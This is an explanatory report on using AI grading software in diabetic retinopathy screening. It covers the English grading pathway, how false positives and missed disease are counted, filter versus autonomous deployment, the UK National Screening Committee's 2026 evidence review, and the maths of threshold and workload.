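# Human Review of AI in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening: False Positives, Missed Disease and Clinician Workload

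## How diabetic eye screening works and what the AI does in it

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but for much of its course the person notices nothing wrong. The four UK countries therefore invite people with diabetes aged 12 or over to have their retinas photographed every year or two, and trained graders check the photographs for damage that needs attention. Just over a million people attended in England in 2020–21, according to the UK National Screening Committee's evidence review *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026). Each visit produces at least four images, which up to three people grade. An AI grading system is software that does some of this grading. Scotland and Portugal already use one, but in England people still do all the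 grading.

Diabetic retinopathy develops in stages. In background retinopathy, tiny bulges called microaneurysms form in the vessel walls and sometimes leak, usually without affecting sight. Pre-proliferative retinopathy brings heavier bleeding and more widespread changes. In proliferative retinopathy, so many vessels have closed that the retina is short of blood and grows new ones. These new vessels are fragile. They bleed, scar and can pull the retina away from the back of the eye. Maculopathy, which can accompany any of these stages, is damage to the macula, the central part of the retina that provides detailed vision.

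Treatment works best before symptoms appear, so screening programmes photograph the eyes of people who have no symptoms. According to the UK National Screening Committee, 33.8% of people with diabetes in the UK had some retinopathy in 2017, and 12.3% had retinopathy that threatened their sight. England began screening in 2003. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, published in Retinal Physician, reports that by 2009–10 retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certifiable blindness among working-age adults there, for the first time in at least five decades. The timing is consistent with a benefit from screening, but blindness certificates alone cannot separate that effect from the effect of better diabetes care.

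### The English grades

In England, each eye gets an R grade for retinopathy and an M grade for maculopathy. Graders record the features they see, and the screening software works out the grades by fixed rules, which the NHS publishes in *Features-based grading outcomes guidance* (updated in 2025). Referable disease is retinopathy or maculopathy severe enough that those rules call for specialist assessment or closer surveillance. The table simplifies the features.

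| Grade | Typical features | Referable? | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No retinopathy | No | Routine screening |
| R1 | Any microaneurysm or haemorrhage | No | Routine screening |
| R2L (pre-proliferative, lower risk) | Eight or more blot haemorrhages, or beaded veins in one quarter of the retina | Yes | Digital surveillance |
| R2H (pre-proliferative, higher risk) | More than 20 haemorrhages or microaneurysms in every quarter, or beaded veins in at least two | Yes | Hospital, routine |
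| R3A (active proliferative) | New vessels, or fresh bleeding in front of the retina | Yes | Hospital, urgent |
| R3S (stable after treatment) | Laser scars and no new activity | Yes | Digital surveillance |
| M0 | No referable maculopathy | No | Depends on the R grade |
| M1 | Exudate (a deposit from leaking vessels) close to the centre of the macula, among other signs | Yes | Digital surveillance or hospital, by risk |
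| U | Images too poor to grade | Not a disease grade | Examination at a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye |

In a digital surveillance clinic, the screening service photographs people's eyes more often than it does in routine screening. Each person's follow-up depends on the worse eye.

Under one of the rules for M1, a microaneurysm near the centre of the macula counts as M1 only if the person's sight in that eye is also poor (6/12 or worse on the letter chart) and nothing else explains the poor sight. Software that receives only the photographs cannot apply this rule.

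Two boundaries on the scale matter most, and NHS Scotland's *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* identifies them as the presence of any retinopathy and the presence of referable retinopathy. In England's grading system, "any disease" starts at R1M0, and "referable disease" covers everything worse than R1M0. Much of the confusion about AI accuracy comes from treating the two as interchangeable.

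### One set of images through the pathway

At a yearly diabetic eye appointment, a screener tests the patient's sight on a letter chart, puts in drops to widen the pupils and takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc, where the optic nerve enters. A primary grader then checks the four images and can finalise the result if they are clear and show no retinopathy or other problem (Taylor and Widdowson, *The management of grading quality*, 2015). The patient gets a letter and, under NHS England rules, another invitation in 12 months, or in 24 if this is the second clear result in a row.

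Suppose instead that the primary grader sees a few microaneurysms in the left eye, which makes R1M0. A secondary grader then reads the images without knowing the first grader's decision (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025, *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*). If the secondary grader agrees on R1M0, the man comes back in a year. If the secondary grader instead notices an exudate near the centre of the macula, which makes M1, an arbitration grader, who can see both earlier grades, decides the grade. If the arbitration grader confirms M1, the images pass to a referral outcome grader, who is an ophthalmologist or a senior grader chosen by the programme's clinical lead, and who decides between surveillance and hospital. The programme tracks how many of these routine referrals go out within three weeks of the visit; the limit for R3A is two weeks.

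Taylor and Widdowson note that some programmes do not arbitrate disagreements between R0 and R1, neither of which leads to referral. In NHS England's pathway chart, R3 and ungradable images skip the secondary grader and go straight to the referral outcome grader. In Macdonald and colleagues' account, the secondary grader also reads those images, so anyone estimating workload from published diagrams should check what the local programme does.

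When the primary grader calls images normal (R0M0), nobody else looks at them unless the programme samples them. Its software randomly selects at least 10% of these results and sends them to a second-level grader. In PHE Screening's *Diabetic eye screening* (2015), the programme's national grading lead explained that local leads must use this sample to find and investigate referable disease that primary graders missed.

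The other 90% rest on one person's reading. Researchers testing software usually treat the programme's final grade as the truth, so if the AI flags an eye that a single grader called normal, they record an AI error. Some of those errors will be the grader's. The UK National Screening Committee review judged the largest English study to be biased in the primary grader's favour. The share of people with a normal result (R0M0) also varies between local providers, from 58% at one to 82% at another in 2016–17, according to *Diabetic eye screening*, NHS guidance on differences in grading outcomes. The reasons are unknown, but the populations, the graders or both may differ.

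### What the software takes in and gives out

An AI grading system, which UK documents call an automated retinal image analysis system (ARIAS), takes in the same photographs and sorts each person's set into disease, no disease or ungradable. The software typically scores how strongly the images suggest disease, then flags the sets that score above a chosen threshold and clears the rest. This threshold can differ from the manufacturer's. In one study that the UK National Screening Committee reviewed, researchers ran a commercial system called RedCAD at three thresholds, including one customised for referral. Some systems can also assign the full range of grades, as a human grader does.

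Older, rule-based software detects features that its designers specified, such as microaneurysms, and classifies images by what it finds. Developers train learned systems on a large number of images labelled with the correct answers. The software adjusts itself until it can tell diseased images from healthy ones, using whatever patterns help. According to Macdonald and colleagues, a programme that adopts a learned system needs a lot of data and has to accept that the results are harder to explain and that the software may change over time.

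The line between rules-based systems and those that learn from examples is not always sharp. Scotland's system, iGradingM, has since 2011 separated images with no retinopathy from those that a person must grade. Macdonald and colleagues call it rules-based, while Fleming, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*, describe it as a support vector machine, a type of classifier that learns from examples. Both descriptions are probably reasonable, since a program can measure features that people chose and still learn how much weight to give them. *Target Product Profile for a Machine Learning–Automated Retinal Imaging Analysis Software* notes that iGradingM cannot process the photographs centred on the optic disc that the other UK programmes take.

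Machine-learning systems vary widely in how much disease they detect. In 2025, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested several on images from an English screening programme in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. The Ophthalmologist's *World-first platform sets new standard for fair and transparent AI evaluation* reports that, across 202,886 visits, the weakest system detected 83.7% of the disease that might need intervention and the strongest detected 98.7%. Claims about what AI can do in screening should therefore specify the product and the threshold used.

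### Counting right and wrong answers

The usual measures of accuracy all come from one table of counts. The example here uses invented numbers for a screening round of 1,000 people whose images are all good enough to grade.

| Final human grade | AI flags | AI clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease (R0M0) | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Background retinopathy only (R1M0) | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Referable disease (R2, R3 or M1) | 48 | 2 | 50 |
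| Everyone | 388 | 612 | 1,000 |

If the target is referable disease, sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 48 of 50, or 96%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, here 610 of 950, or 64%. The false positive rate is the share of people without it whom the test flags, the remaining 36%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 48 of 388, or 12%. This value depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the thousand people had referable disease, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the predictive value would drop below 3%.

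If the target is changed to any disease, the software, the threshold and the flags stay the same, but the 200 flagged people with background retinopathy now count as correct detections. The false positive rate falls to 20% (140 of 700). Sensitivity also falls, to 83%, because the 50 people with background retinopathy whom the software cleared now count as misses.

The false positive rate also depends on where in the pathway false positives are counted. A false alert is an AI flag on a person without the target disease. A false referral is a person without referable disease who is still referred to a specialist after all the checks. With referable disease as the target, the invented round has 340 false alerts among the 950 people without referable disease, or 36%. Suppose graders read all 388 flagged sets and overturn all but 10 of the false alerts. Then 10 of the 950 are referred needlessly,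 about 1%. The same programme, using the same software, could correctly publish a false positive rate of 36%, 20% or 1%, depending on the definition used.

A false alert takes up a grader's time, while a false referral gives someone a worrying letter and an unnecessary hospital visit, and lengthens the queue for people who need treatment. Macdonald and colleagues therefore consider high specificity less crucial when people check the software's flags, provided the programme budgets for the extra grading and the AI's answer does not sway the graders. If nobody checks the flags, every false alert on a person without referable disease becomes a false referral.

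Published figures are hard to compare for these and other reasons. *Target Product Profile for a Machine Learning–Automated Retinal Imaging Analysis Software* reports a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 67.4% for Scotland's software, and 95.7% and 54% for a learned system tested in three UK programmes. Both pairs use yet another target, which counts ungradable images together with referable disease. The images came from different places, and "referable" does not mean the same thing in both, so these differences may affect the newer system's higher sensitivity and its false alert rate of 46% among people it should have cleared, against 33% for the older one. In NHS Scotland's *Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Grading Scheme 2021* (2021), M1 leads to another routine screen in 12 months and only M2 to referral, whereas an English M1 is referable. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy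 Screening with the EyeArt System* reports a specificity of 91.1% for a learned system, measured on over 100,000 visits. The percentages alone don't show how much of the gap between 54% and 91.1% comes from the software and how much from the people, the cameras or the grading. The committee's previous review, in 2021, concluded that comparisons between studies were unlikely to be valid and that rival systems should be tested on the same images in the same study.

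Lowering a system's threshold means it misses less disease but raises more false alerts, so people have more images to read. In the invented round, a lower threshold might catch one of the two missed people but add 80 false alerts, each with a set of images for someone to open. A commercial system called RetinaLyze showed a similar trade-off in a study that the UK National Screening Committee reviewed. At one threshold, it did at least as well as human graders on both sensitivity and specificity for any retinopathy. At a lower threshold, its sensitivity was still comparable to theirs, but its specificity was worse.

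The number of extra images worth reviewing to detect one more case depends on what the software would otherwise have missed. Macdonald and colleagues note that confusing R0 with R1 is unlikely to cause harm, while passing R2, R3 or M1 as normal is likely to cause considerable harm. They want studies to publish the full cross-tabulation of AI results against human grades, because a single sensitivity figure cannot show which of these mistakes the software makes.

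## Choosing which AI results a person reviews

In the invented screening round, the software flagged 388 people and cleared 612. A programme could have human readers check all 1,000 sets of images, only the flagged sets, or none before referral. The choice determines which of the AI's mistakes a reader could catch. In the table below, an audit sample is a random share of AI-negative cases that human readers check to estimate how much disease the AI misses.

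| Arrangement | Who sees what | Error nobody checks | Where in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an aid on every image | A grader reads every set with the AI's answer to hand | Disease that both the AI and the grader miss | A screening programme in Spain |
| AI filter before the first grader | The first grader reads flagged and ungradable sets, plus the audit sample | Disease in cleared sets outside the audit sample | Scotland; Singapore has a similar system |
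| AI in place of the first grader | The second grader reads flagged and ungradable sets, plus the audit sample | Disease in cleared sets outside the audit sample | Proposed for England; Portugal uses AI for primary grading |
| Deferral of selected cases | A clinician reads the cases that a rule picks out, and the AI decides the rest | The AI's misses and false alerts in the cases it keeps | Mainly research |
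| Autonomous use | Nobody reads the images before the AI's result decides referral | Disease the AI clears, and false alerts until a specialist examines the patient | Primary care and diabetes clinics in the United States |

An unchecked miss can last a long time, because someone whom the software wrongly clears could wait two years for another photograph.

When AI is used as an aid, a person still looks at every image, so this approach saves the least reading. In the Spanish programme, general practitioners grade the images first. According to the UK National Screening Committee's 2026 evidence review, they passed a smaller share of images to the second level after they began using AI, and ophthalmologists judged that a larger share of the people they referred needed an eye examination. This suggests better sorting, but the study compared results before and after the change, so something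 else may have caused the improvement.

### Filter or replacement

The labels for these two arrangements are easily confused. The committee's reviewers call Scotland's software a primary grader, but it works as a filter because a first-level human grader reads everything it flags. Comparing programmes therefore requires knowing who reads a flagged set first.

The invented round shows how the two differ in workload. Suppose the audit sample is 10%, every grader reaches the final grade at the first attempt, and nothing goes to arbitration.

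| Pathway | Sets the first grader reads | Sets the second grader reads | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current English pathway | 1,000 | 370 | 1,370 |
| AI filter | 449 | 273 | 722 |
| AI in place of the first grader | 0 | 449 | 449 |

Replacing the first grader saves the most reading overall, but it gives second graders more work than they have now, because no one removes the AI's false alerts before the images reach them. It could also add to arbitration. The software flags 140 people who have no retinopathy, and if the programme treats each overturned flag as a disagreement between graders, an arbitration grader has to read those 140 image sets too. The programme would need a rule for these cases, because the software's "disease" result is not a grade that can be compared with R0 or R1.

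If the AI is used as a filter, two people normally agree that someone has referable disease before the images go for a referral decision, whereas only one person makes that judgment if the AI is used as a replacement. Both arrangements protect equally against disease the AI misses. In the invented round, the AI clears two people with referable disease, and each has a one in ten chance of being selected for the audit sample.

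Singapore has deployed SELENA+ nationally in a similar semi-automated arrangement. Retinal Physician reports that economic modelling estimated a saving of 20% of screening costs. A later section covers how filters have performed in practice, including Scotland's.

### The case for autonomous use

In December 2026, Coös County Family Health Services, a primary care provider in rural New Hampshire, began offering retinal photographs at routine appointments. An autonomous system called LumineticsCore analyses them while the patient is there. Head Topics' *New Hampshire FQHC Deploys AI for Diabetes Eye Screening* reports that if the software detects disease, staff refer the patient to EyeCare America, a charitable scheme, and help to book a visit with a volunteer ophthalmologist. The American Academy of Ophthalmology leads the two-year pilot, which aims to screen at least half of the centre's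 patients with diabetes who are due for an eye examination.

Autonomous use makes most sense in places like this, where the realistic alternative to an AI result is often no examination at all. Estimates of how many people go unexamined differ. The New Hampshire announcement reports that six in ten people with diabetes skip the yearly examination. EyeWiki's *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* gives a national baseline of 62.3% who are screened, which would mean that fewer than four in ten are missed. It also reports that 76% of insured patients receive proper screening, compared with 36% of uninsured patients. The New Hampshire figure may therefore be too high for the country as a whole but about right for people without insurance.

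Other places are short of specialists. Retinal Physician estimates that the world has 233,000 ophthalmologists and 589 million adults with diabetes, or roughly one ophthalmologist for every 2,500 of these adults. Most ophthalmologists work in high-income countries, while about 80% of people with diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries.

AI eye examinations improved access to screening in a randomised trial of young people with diabetes. The researchers gave one group an AI examination at the diabetes clinic and referred the other to an eye-care professional in the usual way. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the other group. Ya Libnan's *AI is helping save eyesight before it is lost* (2026) reports that the trial enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21, and that 16 of the 25 with abnormal AI results went on to see an eye-care professional.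 The other nine did not, even though they received their results immediately.

The trial compared a camera in the clinic with an appointment somewhere else. Completion would probably have risen just as much if the clinic had taken the photographs and a grader had read them the next day, so the result is better evidence for putting cameras in clinics than for removing human graders. Autonomous software also gives an answer before the patient leaves, which may matter in its own right. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up as the comparison group.

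Clinics also need to produce usable images without specialist staff. *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026), from the manufacturer AEYE Health, describes a study in which one operator with an hour's training obtained a result for 245 of 256 patients without dilating their pupils. This figure doesn't measure whether the results were correct. Conditions also vary. In a Thai study that Retinal Physician describes, a system rejected between 8% and 39% of images for poor quality, and bad lighting and weak internet connections disrupted the clinics.

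A system that needs no specialist still requires money and staff time. Grayson Armstrong, an ophthalmologist who studies AI screening for underserved patients, warns that many of these tools are expensive and that taking retinal images uses time that understaffed clinics often lack (Steinzor and Armstrong, 2026, *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care*).

### The case for keeping a person in the pathway

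The trial behind the first US authorisation tested 900 primary care patients and found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for retinopathy that was more than mild. Suppose the software did equally well on 1,000 people, 50 of whom had that level of disease. It would correctly refer 44 people, miss six and wrongly refer 88, so two of every three people it referred would not need to see a specialist. A grader who reviewed the 132 flagged sets of images could stop many of the false referrals before anyone received a worrying result.

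Other products could do much worse. When Rudnicka and colleagues compared eight systems in London, the software flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy, depending on the system. Autonomous software would refer everyone it flagged, so rates near the top of that range would be hardest to manage in a region with few specialists.

Human graders also notice signs of eye diseases other than diabetic retinopathy. In England, if a primary grader sees such signs, the images go straight to the referral outcome grader. Software that looks only for diabetic damage isn't designed to flag them. This is a good argument for human reading, but it counts against AI filters as well as autonomous use, because if the software clears a set of images and the audit misses that set, nobody sees the other disease. Only having a person read every image fully answers the objection. Some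 developers are working on broader software, and Armstrong's team uses AI to look for glaucoma as well as retinopathy.

Responsibility for mistakes is also less clear with software. When a grader wrongly clears an image, the programme can review that grader's work, retrain the person and check other images from the same period. When software wrongly clears one, responsibility might lie with the manufacturer, the clinic that bought it, or whoever chose the threshold. Retinal Physician cites surveys in which patients and practitioners supported AI screening on condition that people kept oversight of it. That condition doesn't settle whether a filter is acceptable, because people would oversee every referral but not most all-clears.

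The balance depends largely on what services a place already has. England has trained graders and an established invitation system, though uptake fell from 82.7% in 2017–18 to 67.9% in 2020–21. Dropping human review there would save grading time but do little for people who don't attend. In a rural clinic with no graders, some false referrals may be acceptable if the software finds disease that would otherwise be missed. But the clinic also needs to arrange for ophthalmologists to see the people it refers, as the New Hampshire pilot did, or it will find disease that nobody treats.

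### The UK's 2026 evidence review

In 2024 the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the NHS, received a proposal to replace the primary grader in England with AI. The second grader would read every image set that the AI flagged or could not grade, along with a random 10% of those it cleared. The rest of the pathway would stay the same. The proposers expected the change to cut costs by reducing the number of human grading sessions.

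The committee commissioned an outside team to review the evidence, and the team reported in March 2026. The team considered using the AI to replace the primary grader, as proposed, or to filter images before the primary grader reads them. It did not consider autonomous use. It judged the evidence against four of the committee's criteria for screening.

| Criteria | What they ask for | Reviewers' finding |
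|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | A simple, safe, precise and validated test with an agreed cut-off | Met for some systems |
| 11 | High-quality randomised trials showing that the programme reduces illness or death | Not met |
| 14 | Value for money | Not met |

The finding on accuracy depends heavily on the London study. Only three of the eight systems (EyeArt 3.0.0, EyeCheckup AI and one made by NEC) matched human graders' sensitivity for referable disease, including across age and ethnic groups. All three had lower specificity than the graders, so the reviewers thought they might work better as filters than as primary graders. A programme that used them as primary graders would need to find out how second graders coped with the extra referrals.

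The reviewers found no randomised trial that compared the effectiveness of the proposed pathway with that of the current one. They relied on four before-and-after studies from Spain and the United States. None of these studies sampled patients at random or measured whether patients kept more of their sight, and three did not properly account for other differences between the groups.

There was even less evidence on cost. Retinal Physician puts the possible NHS saving at £8 million to £10 million a year, but the reviewers found no UK economic evaluation published since 2020. The five studies in the committee's 2021 review dated from 2007 to 2017 and covered older software, which they generally found cheaper but less effective than manual grading.

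The reviewers nevertheless thought the evidence strong enough for an in-service evaluation, which tests the software within the working screening programme. Some systems were accurate enough to try, and the main unknown was how the whole pathway would perform with people and software working together. More studies on stored images cannot show this. A conventional trial with sight loss as its outcome might not show it either, because UK programmes miss little sight-threatening disease and retinopathy progresses slowly, so there could be too few cases of sight loss to detect a difference.

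If sight loss is too rare for a trial to detect a difference, an evaluation over a few years of routine use will not detect one either, and the programme will have to judge safety mainly by the referable disease that the software misses. This makes the size of the audit sample important, and the reviewers suggested raising it above 10%, at least for a time.

Retinal Physician concludes more firmly, from much the same accuracy data, that the evidence already supports using AI in established programmes as a first pass before human grading. The committee's criteria are stricter because they cover patient outcomes and cost as well as accuracy. The committee's more cautious reading seems right for a national programme that screens more than a million people a year. An in-service evaluation would let the NHS start using the software while it collects the missing evidence.

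The review does not itself change policy. The UK National Screening Committee invited comments until 3 August 2026 and said it would consider them before updating its recommendation (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). It appears not to have issued a new recommendation by early December 2026, so it still does not recommend automated grading in the UK programmes.

### What the rules require

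In the United States, a clinic can let authorised software decide on referral without a clinician reading the images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared three systems for diabetic retinopathy: LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. BlueChoice's insurance coverage policy, *Retinal Telescreening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, dates the first authorisation to 2018, for LumineticsCore (then called IDx-DR), and EyeArt's to 2020. It lists IDx-DR as an analyser for one camera, the Topcon NW400. Before relying on a product's authorisation, a clinic should therefore check that it covers the clinic's own camera.

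The American Medical Association has a billing code, 92229, for retinal imaging with autonomous analysis at the point of care, and different codes for images that people read remotely. A code lets a clinic submit a claim but does not oblige an insurer to pay it. BlueChoice, for example, says it may treat remote screening with manual grading as medically necessary, and has a separate rule for images that AI interprets.

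In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when it is wrong. The article does not require a clinician to read every image, so a filter could comply with its wording if the programme gave someone the information and authority to step in. These duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices in late 2026.

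The UK may change its own rules. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September, proposes a future regulatory framework, and one of its three main chapters covers responsibility across the health system. In the foreword, the commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, report that the public wants human oversight and clear accountability. The recommendations do not bind screening programmes now. A programme that introduces a filter in the meantime should decide in advance who is responsible for the all-clear letters, because no grader will have looked at the images of most people who receive one.

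## Setting the threshold and estimating false positives and workload

Before a programme uses AI as a filter, it needs to estimate how many image sets its graders will read and how many people will get a wrong result. These numbers depend on how common referable disease is, how accurate the software is at the chosen threshold, and how accurately graders read the sets it flags.

### A worked example

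Suppose 10,000 people attend screening, all with gradable images, and 10% of them have referable disease. The AI has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. It flags 950 of the 1,000 people with referable disease and misses 50. It also falsely flags 1,800 (20%) of the 9,000 people without it. Graders therefore receive 2,750 flagged image sets, about two in three of which are false alerts.

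The AI clears the other 7,250 people. With a 10% audit sample, graders read 725 of those sets as well, so they read 3,475 in all instead of 10,000.

Suppose one grader reads each flagged set with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. The grader wrongly refers 90 of the 1,800 people with false alerts and wrongly clears about 48 of the 950 with referable disease. Adding the AI's 50 misses gives about 98 missed cases, or slightly fewer if the audit sample catches some of them.

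The same grader reading all 10,000 sets without AI would miss 50 people and wrongly refer 450. The filter therefore cuts false referrals by four-fifths but nearly doubles missed disease. More disease is missed because both the AI and the grader have to spot it before anyone refers the patient, and 95% of 95% is about 90%. Programmes that use a filter therefore need an AI with very high sensitivity. At 99%, total missed cases would fall to about 60.

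### When the AI and the grader make the same mistakes

The figure of 90 false referrals assumes that the grader finds the AI's false alerts no harder than other images of healthy eyes. That is optimistic, because an image the AI misclassifies may also be hard for a person to judge. If the grader clears only 80% of the false alerts, 360 false referrals remain.

An equally skilled grader could clear a smaller share of the AI's false alerts. A grader with 95% specificity would make 450 false referrals across all 9,000 people without referable disease. If 360 of those referrals are for sets that the AI also flags, the grader clears only 80% of the false alerts, even though their overall specificity is still 95%.

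Shared errors have the opposite effect on missed disease. If the 50 people the grader would miss were the same 50 the AI misses, the filter would miss no more disease than the grader alone.

Doshi and Shah (2026), in *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, provide data on how far two readers' errors can overlap, although both of their readers were AI models. A small model sorted 733 photographs from a public collection, and a larger model then graded the ones it flagged. Their percentages imply that the small model raised 68 false alerts among the 435 images without referable disease. The larger model, when tested on every image, raised 35. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, the larger model would have confirmed five or six of the small model's 68 false alerts, but it confirmed 34.

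Two programs probably share more errors than a program and a person do. Some of the overlap could also come from wrong labels in the collection, since both programs would be marked wrong for a correct answer. Even so, the result is a good reason to plan for 360 false referrals as well as 90.

Doshi and Shah also found that letting the larger model overrule the small one raised specificity from 84.4% to 92.2% but lowered sensitivity from 99.0% to 95.0%, because the larger model cancelled 12 correct flags. Under their alternative rule, the larger model could grade the severity of a flagged image but could not cancel the referral. This rule kept sensitivity at 99.0% but removed none of the false alerts.

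### The formulas, with two other cases

The table gives the formulas and applies them to three cases. N is the number of people screened, p is the share with referable disease, and Se and Sp are the AI's sensitivity and specificity. The audit share is a, the grader's sensitivity on flagged sets is g, and the share of false alerts the grader clears is c. The formulas count one reading per set, so a programme that sends some sets to a second grader or arbitration needs to add those readings.

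| Quantity | Formula | Original example | AI at 90% and 90% | Original AI, 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People the AI flags | N × [p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)] | 2,750 | 1,800 | 2,150 |
| False alerts | N × (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) | 1,800 | 900 | 1,960 |
| AI's misses | N × p × (1 − Se) | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value of a flag | (flags − false alerts) ÷ flags | 35% | 50% | 9% |
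| Audit readings | a × (N − flags) | 725 | 820 | 785 |
| All readings | flags + audit readings | 3,475 | 2,620 | 2,935 |
| False referrals if c is 95% | false alerts × (1 − c) | 90 | 45 | 98 |
| False referrals if c is 80% | false alerts × (1 − c) | 360 | 180 | 392 |
| Missed disease after the grader's check | N × p × (1 − Se × g) | 98 | 145 | 20 |

Switching to a different product or raising the current one's threshold could change the AI's sensitivity and specificity to 90% each. This would save 855 readings and halve the false alerts, but about 47 more people with referable disease would go undetected.

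Lower prevalence barely reduces the workload. In the last column, referable disease is a fifth as common as in the original example, but graders still read 2,935 sets because most flags come from people without the disease. They read about 11 flagged sets for each person with referable disease, compared with three in the original example.

An early trial at a primary care practice near Perth, Australia, had the same problem. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports on a camera and AI system used there for six months from December 2016. Nurses photographed 193 patients, the software emailed a result to the doctor, and an ophthalmologist also read every image. The AI flagged 17 patients, of whom two had disease that needed referral and 15 were false positives.

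The system's specificity at the practice was 92%, close to the 93% it had achieved on stored images, but only 12% of its flags were correct. Only 1% of the patients had referable disease, compared with roughly a third of the people in the image collections that researchers had used to validate such systems. If a third of the patients had had referable disease, about 86% of the flags would have been correct at the same specificity.

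Six of the false alerts came from drusen, pale deposits under the retina that can look like exudates. Others came from reflections, a dirty lens or uneven light. Software has improved since, and two cases are far too few to measure sensitivity, but false alerts can still outnumber true ones when few patients have the disease. Kanagasingam and colleagues concluded that an ophthalmologist should review flagged images before anyone refers the patient. At that practice, this would have meant reviewing fewer than one patient in ten.

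### Choosing a threshold by cost

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between missed disease and false alerts. It plots sensitivity (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) at each possible threshold. The curve usually rises steeply at first, when the threshold is high and the software flags only obvious disease. It then flattens as lower thresholds add many false alerts for each extra case found.

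The best point on the curve depends on the cost of each kind of error. For each person screened, the expected cost of errors is:

p × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false positive rate × cost of a false positive

Suppose a slightly lower threshold raises sensitivity by a small amount, s, and the false positive rate by a small amount, f. The programme saves p × s × the cost of a miss, and pays (1 − p) × f × the cost of a false positive. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the saving is larger. The best threshold is where the two are equal, which is where the slope of the curve, s ÷ f, satisfies:

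slope of the ROC curve = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a miss)

When disease is rare or false positives are expensive, the right-hand side is large, so the best point lies on the steep part of the curve, where the threshold is high. The best threshold is lower when missing disease is very harmful.

If the software offers only a few thresholds, the programme can compare them in pairs. Suppose a product has two settings, one with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and the other with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Switching from the first to the second raises sensitivity by 5 points and the false positive rate by 10, so the slope between them is 0.5. At 10% prevalence, (1 − p) ÷ p is 9. Dividing this by the slope gives 18, so the switch is worthwhile if a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a false positive. At 2% prevalence, a miss would have to be more than 98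 times as bad.

The cost of a false positive depends on whether a grader checks the AI's flags. Suppose reading one set of images costs one unit and a needless hospital visit costs 20 (both invented figures). With a grader who clears 95% of false alerts, the more sensitive setting adds 855 readings and 45 false referrals, for a total of 1,755 units. It finds about 47 more people with disease, at roughly 37 units each. Without a grader, the same change adds 900 false referrals and finds 50 more people with disease, at 360 units each.

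A programme willing to spend up to 100 units to find one more person should therefore choose the more sensitive setting if graders check the flags, and the less sensitive one if they don't. If the grader shares some of the AI's errors and clears only 80% of the false alerts, finding each extra person takes about 94 units, just under the 100-unit limit.

A programme should count the misses at each threshold separately for each grade, because the harm from a miss depends on the grade. A missed patient with mild maculopathy might have gone to a surveillance clinic if the disease had been detected, while one with active proliferative disease could lose sight before the next appointment.

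### Eight systems on the same images

The London comparison provides real figures for these formulas. Rudnicka and colleagues invited the makers of 25 systems to take part, and eight agreed. Some of those who withdrew said they were not confident their software would do well on the images. The eight systems may therefore be better than average, at least on images from a population like London's.

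The researchers used every screening visit to the North East London programme in 2021 and 2022. No developer had trained software on these images, and none of the companies could see the human grades. Of 202,886 visits, 201,438 had complete grades and went into the analysis. The table shows the results at each system's main threshold.

| System | Sensitivity for referable disease | Flagged among people with no retinopathy | Flagged among people with background retinopathy only | Share of all visits sent to graders | Positive predictive value |
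|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 61.4% | 96.6% | 73.5% | 16.9% |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 | 98.2% | 26.4% | 84.5% | 48.5% | 26.1% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 64.9% | 18.5% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8% | 13.2% | 66.3% | 34.1% | 33.5% |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2% | 38.9% | 60.8% | 49.8% | 22.1% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 8.6% | 54.3% | 28.3% | 39.4% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 4.3% | 44.1% | 22.8% | 47.0% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 18.2% | 46.1% | 32.7% | 32.7% |

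A flag in this study meant that the software found some retinopathy, could not assess an image or failed to process it. Many of the false alerts for referable disease were therefore correct detections of milder disease. About half of EyeArt's false alerts and about three-quarters of MONA's were for people with background retinopathy. Graders still have to read those people's image sets, but in England two people already read most sets with background retinopathy.

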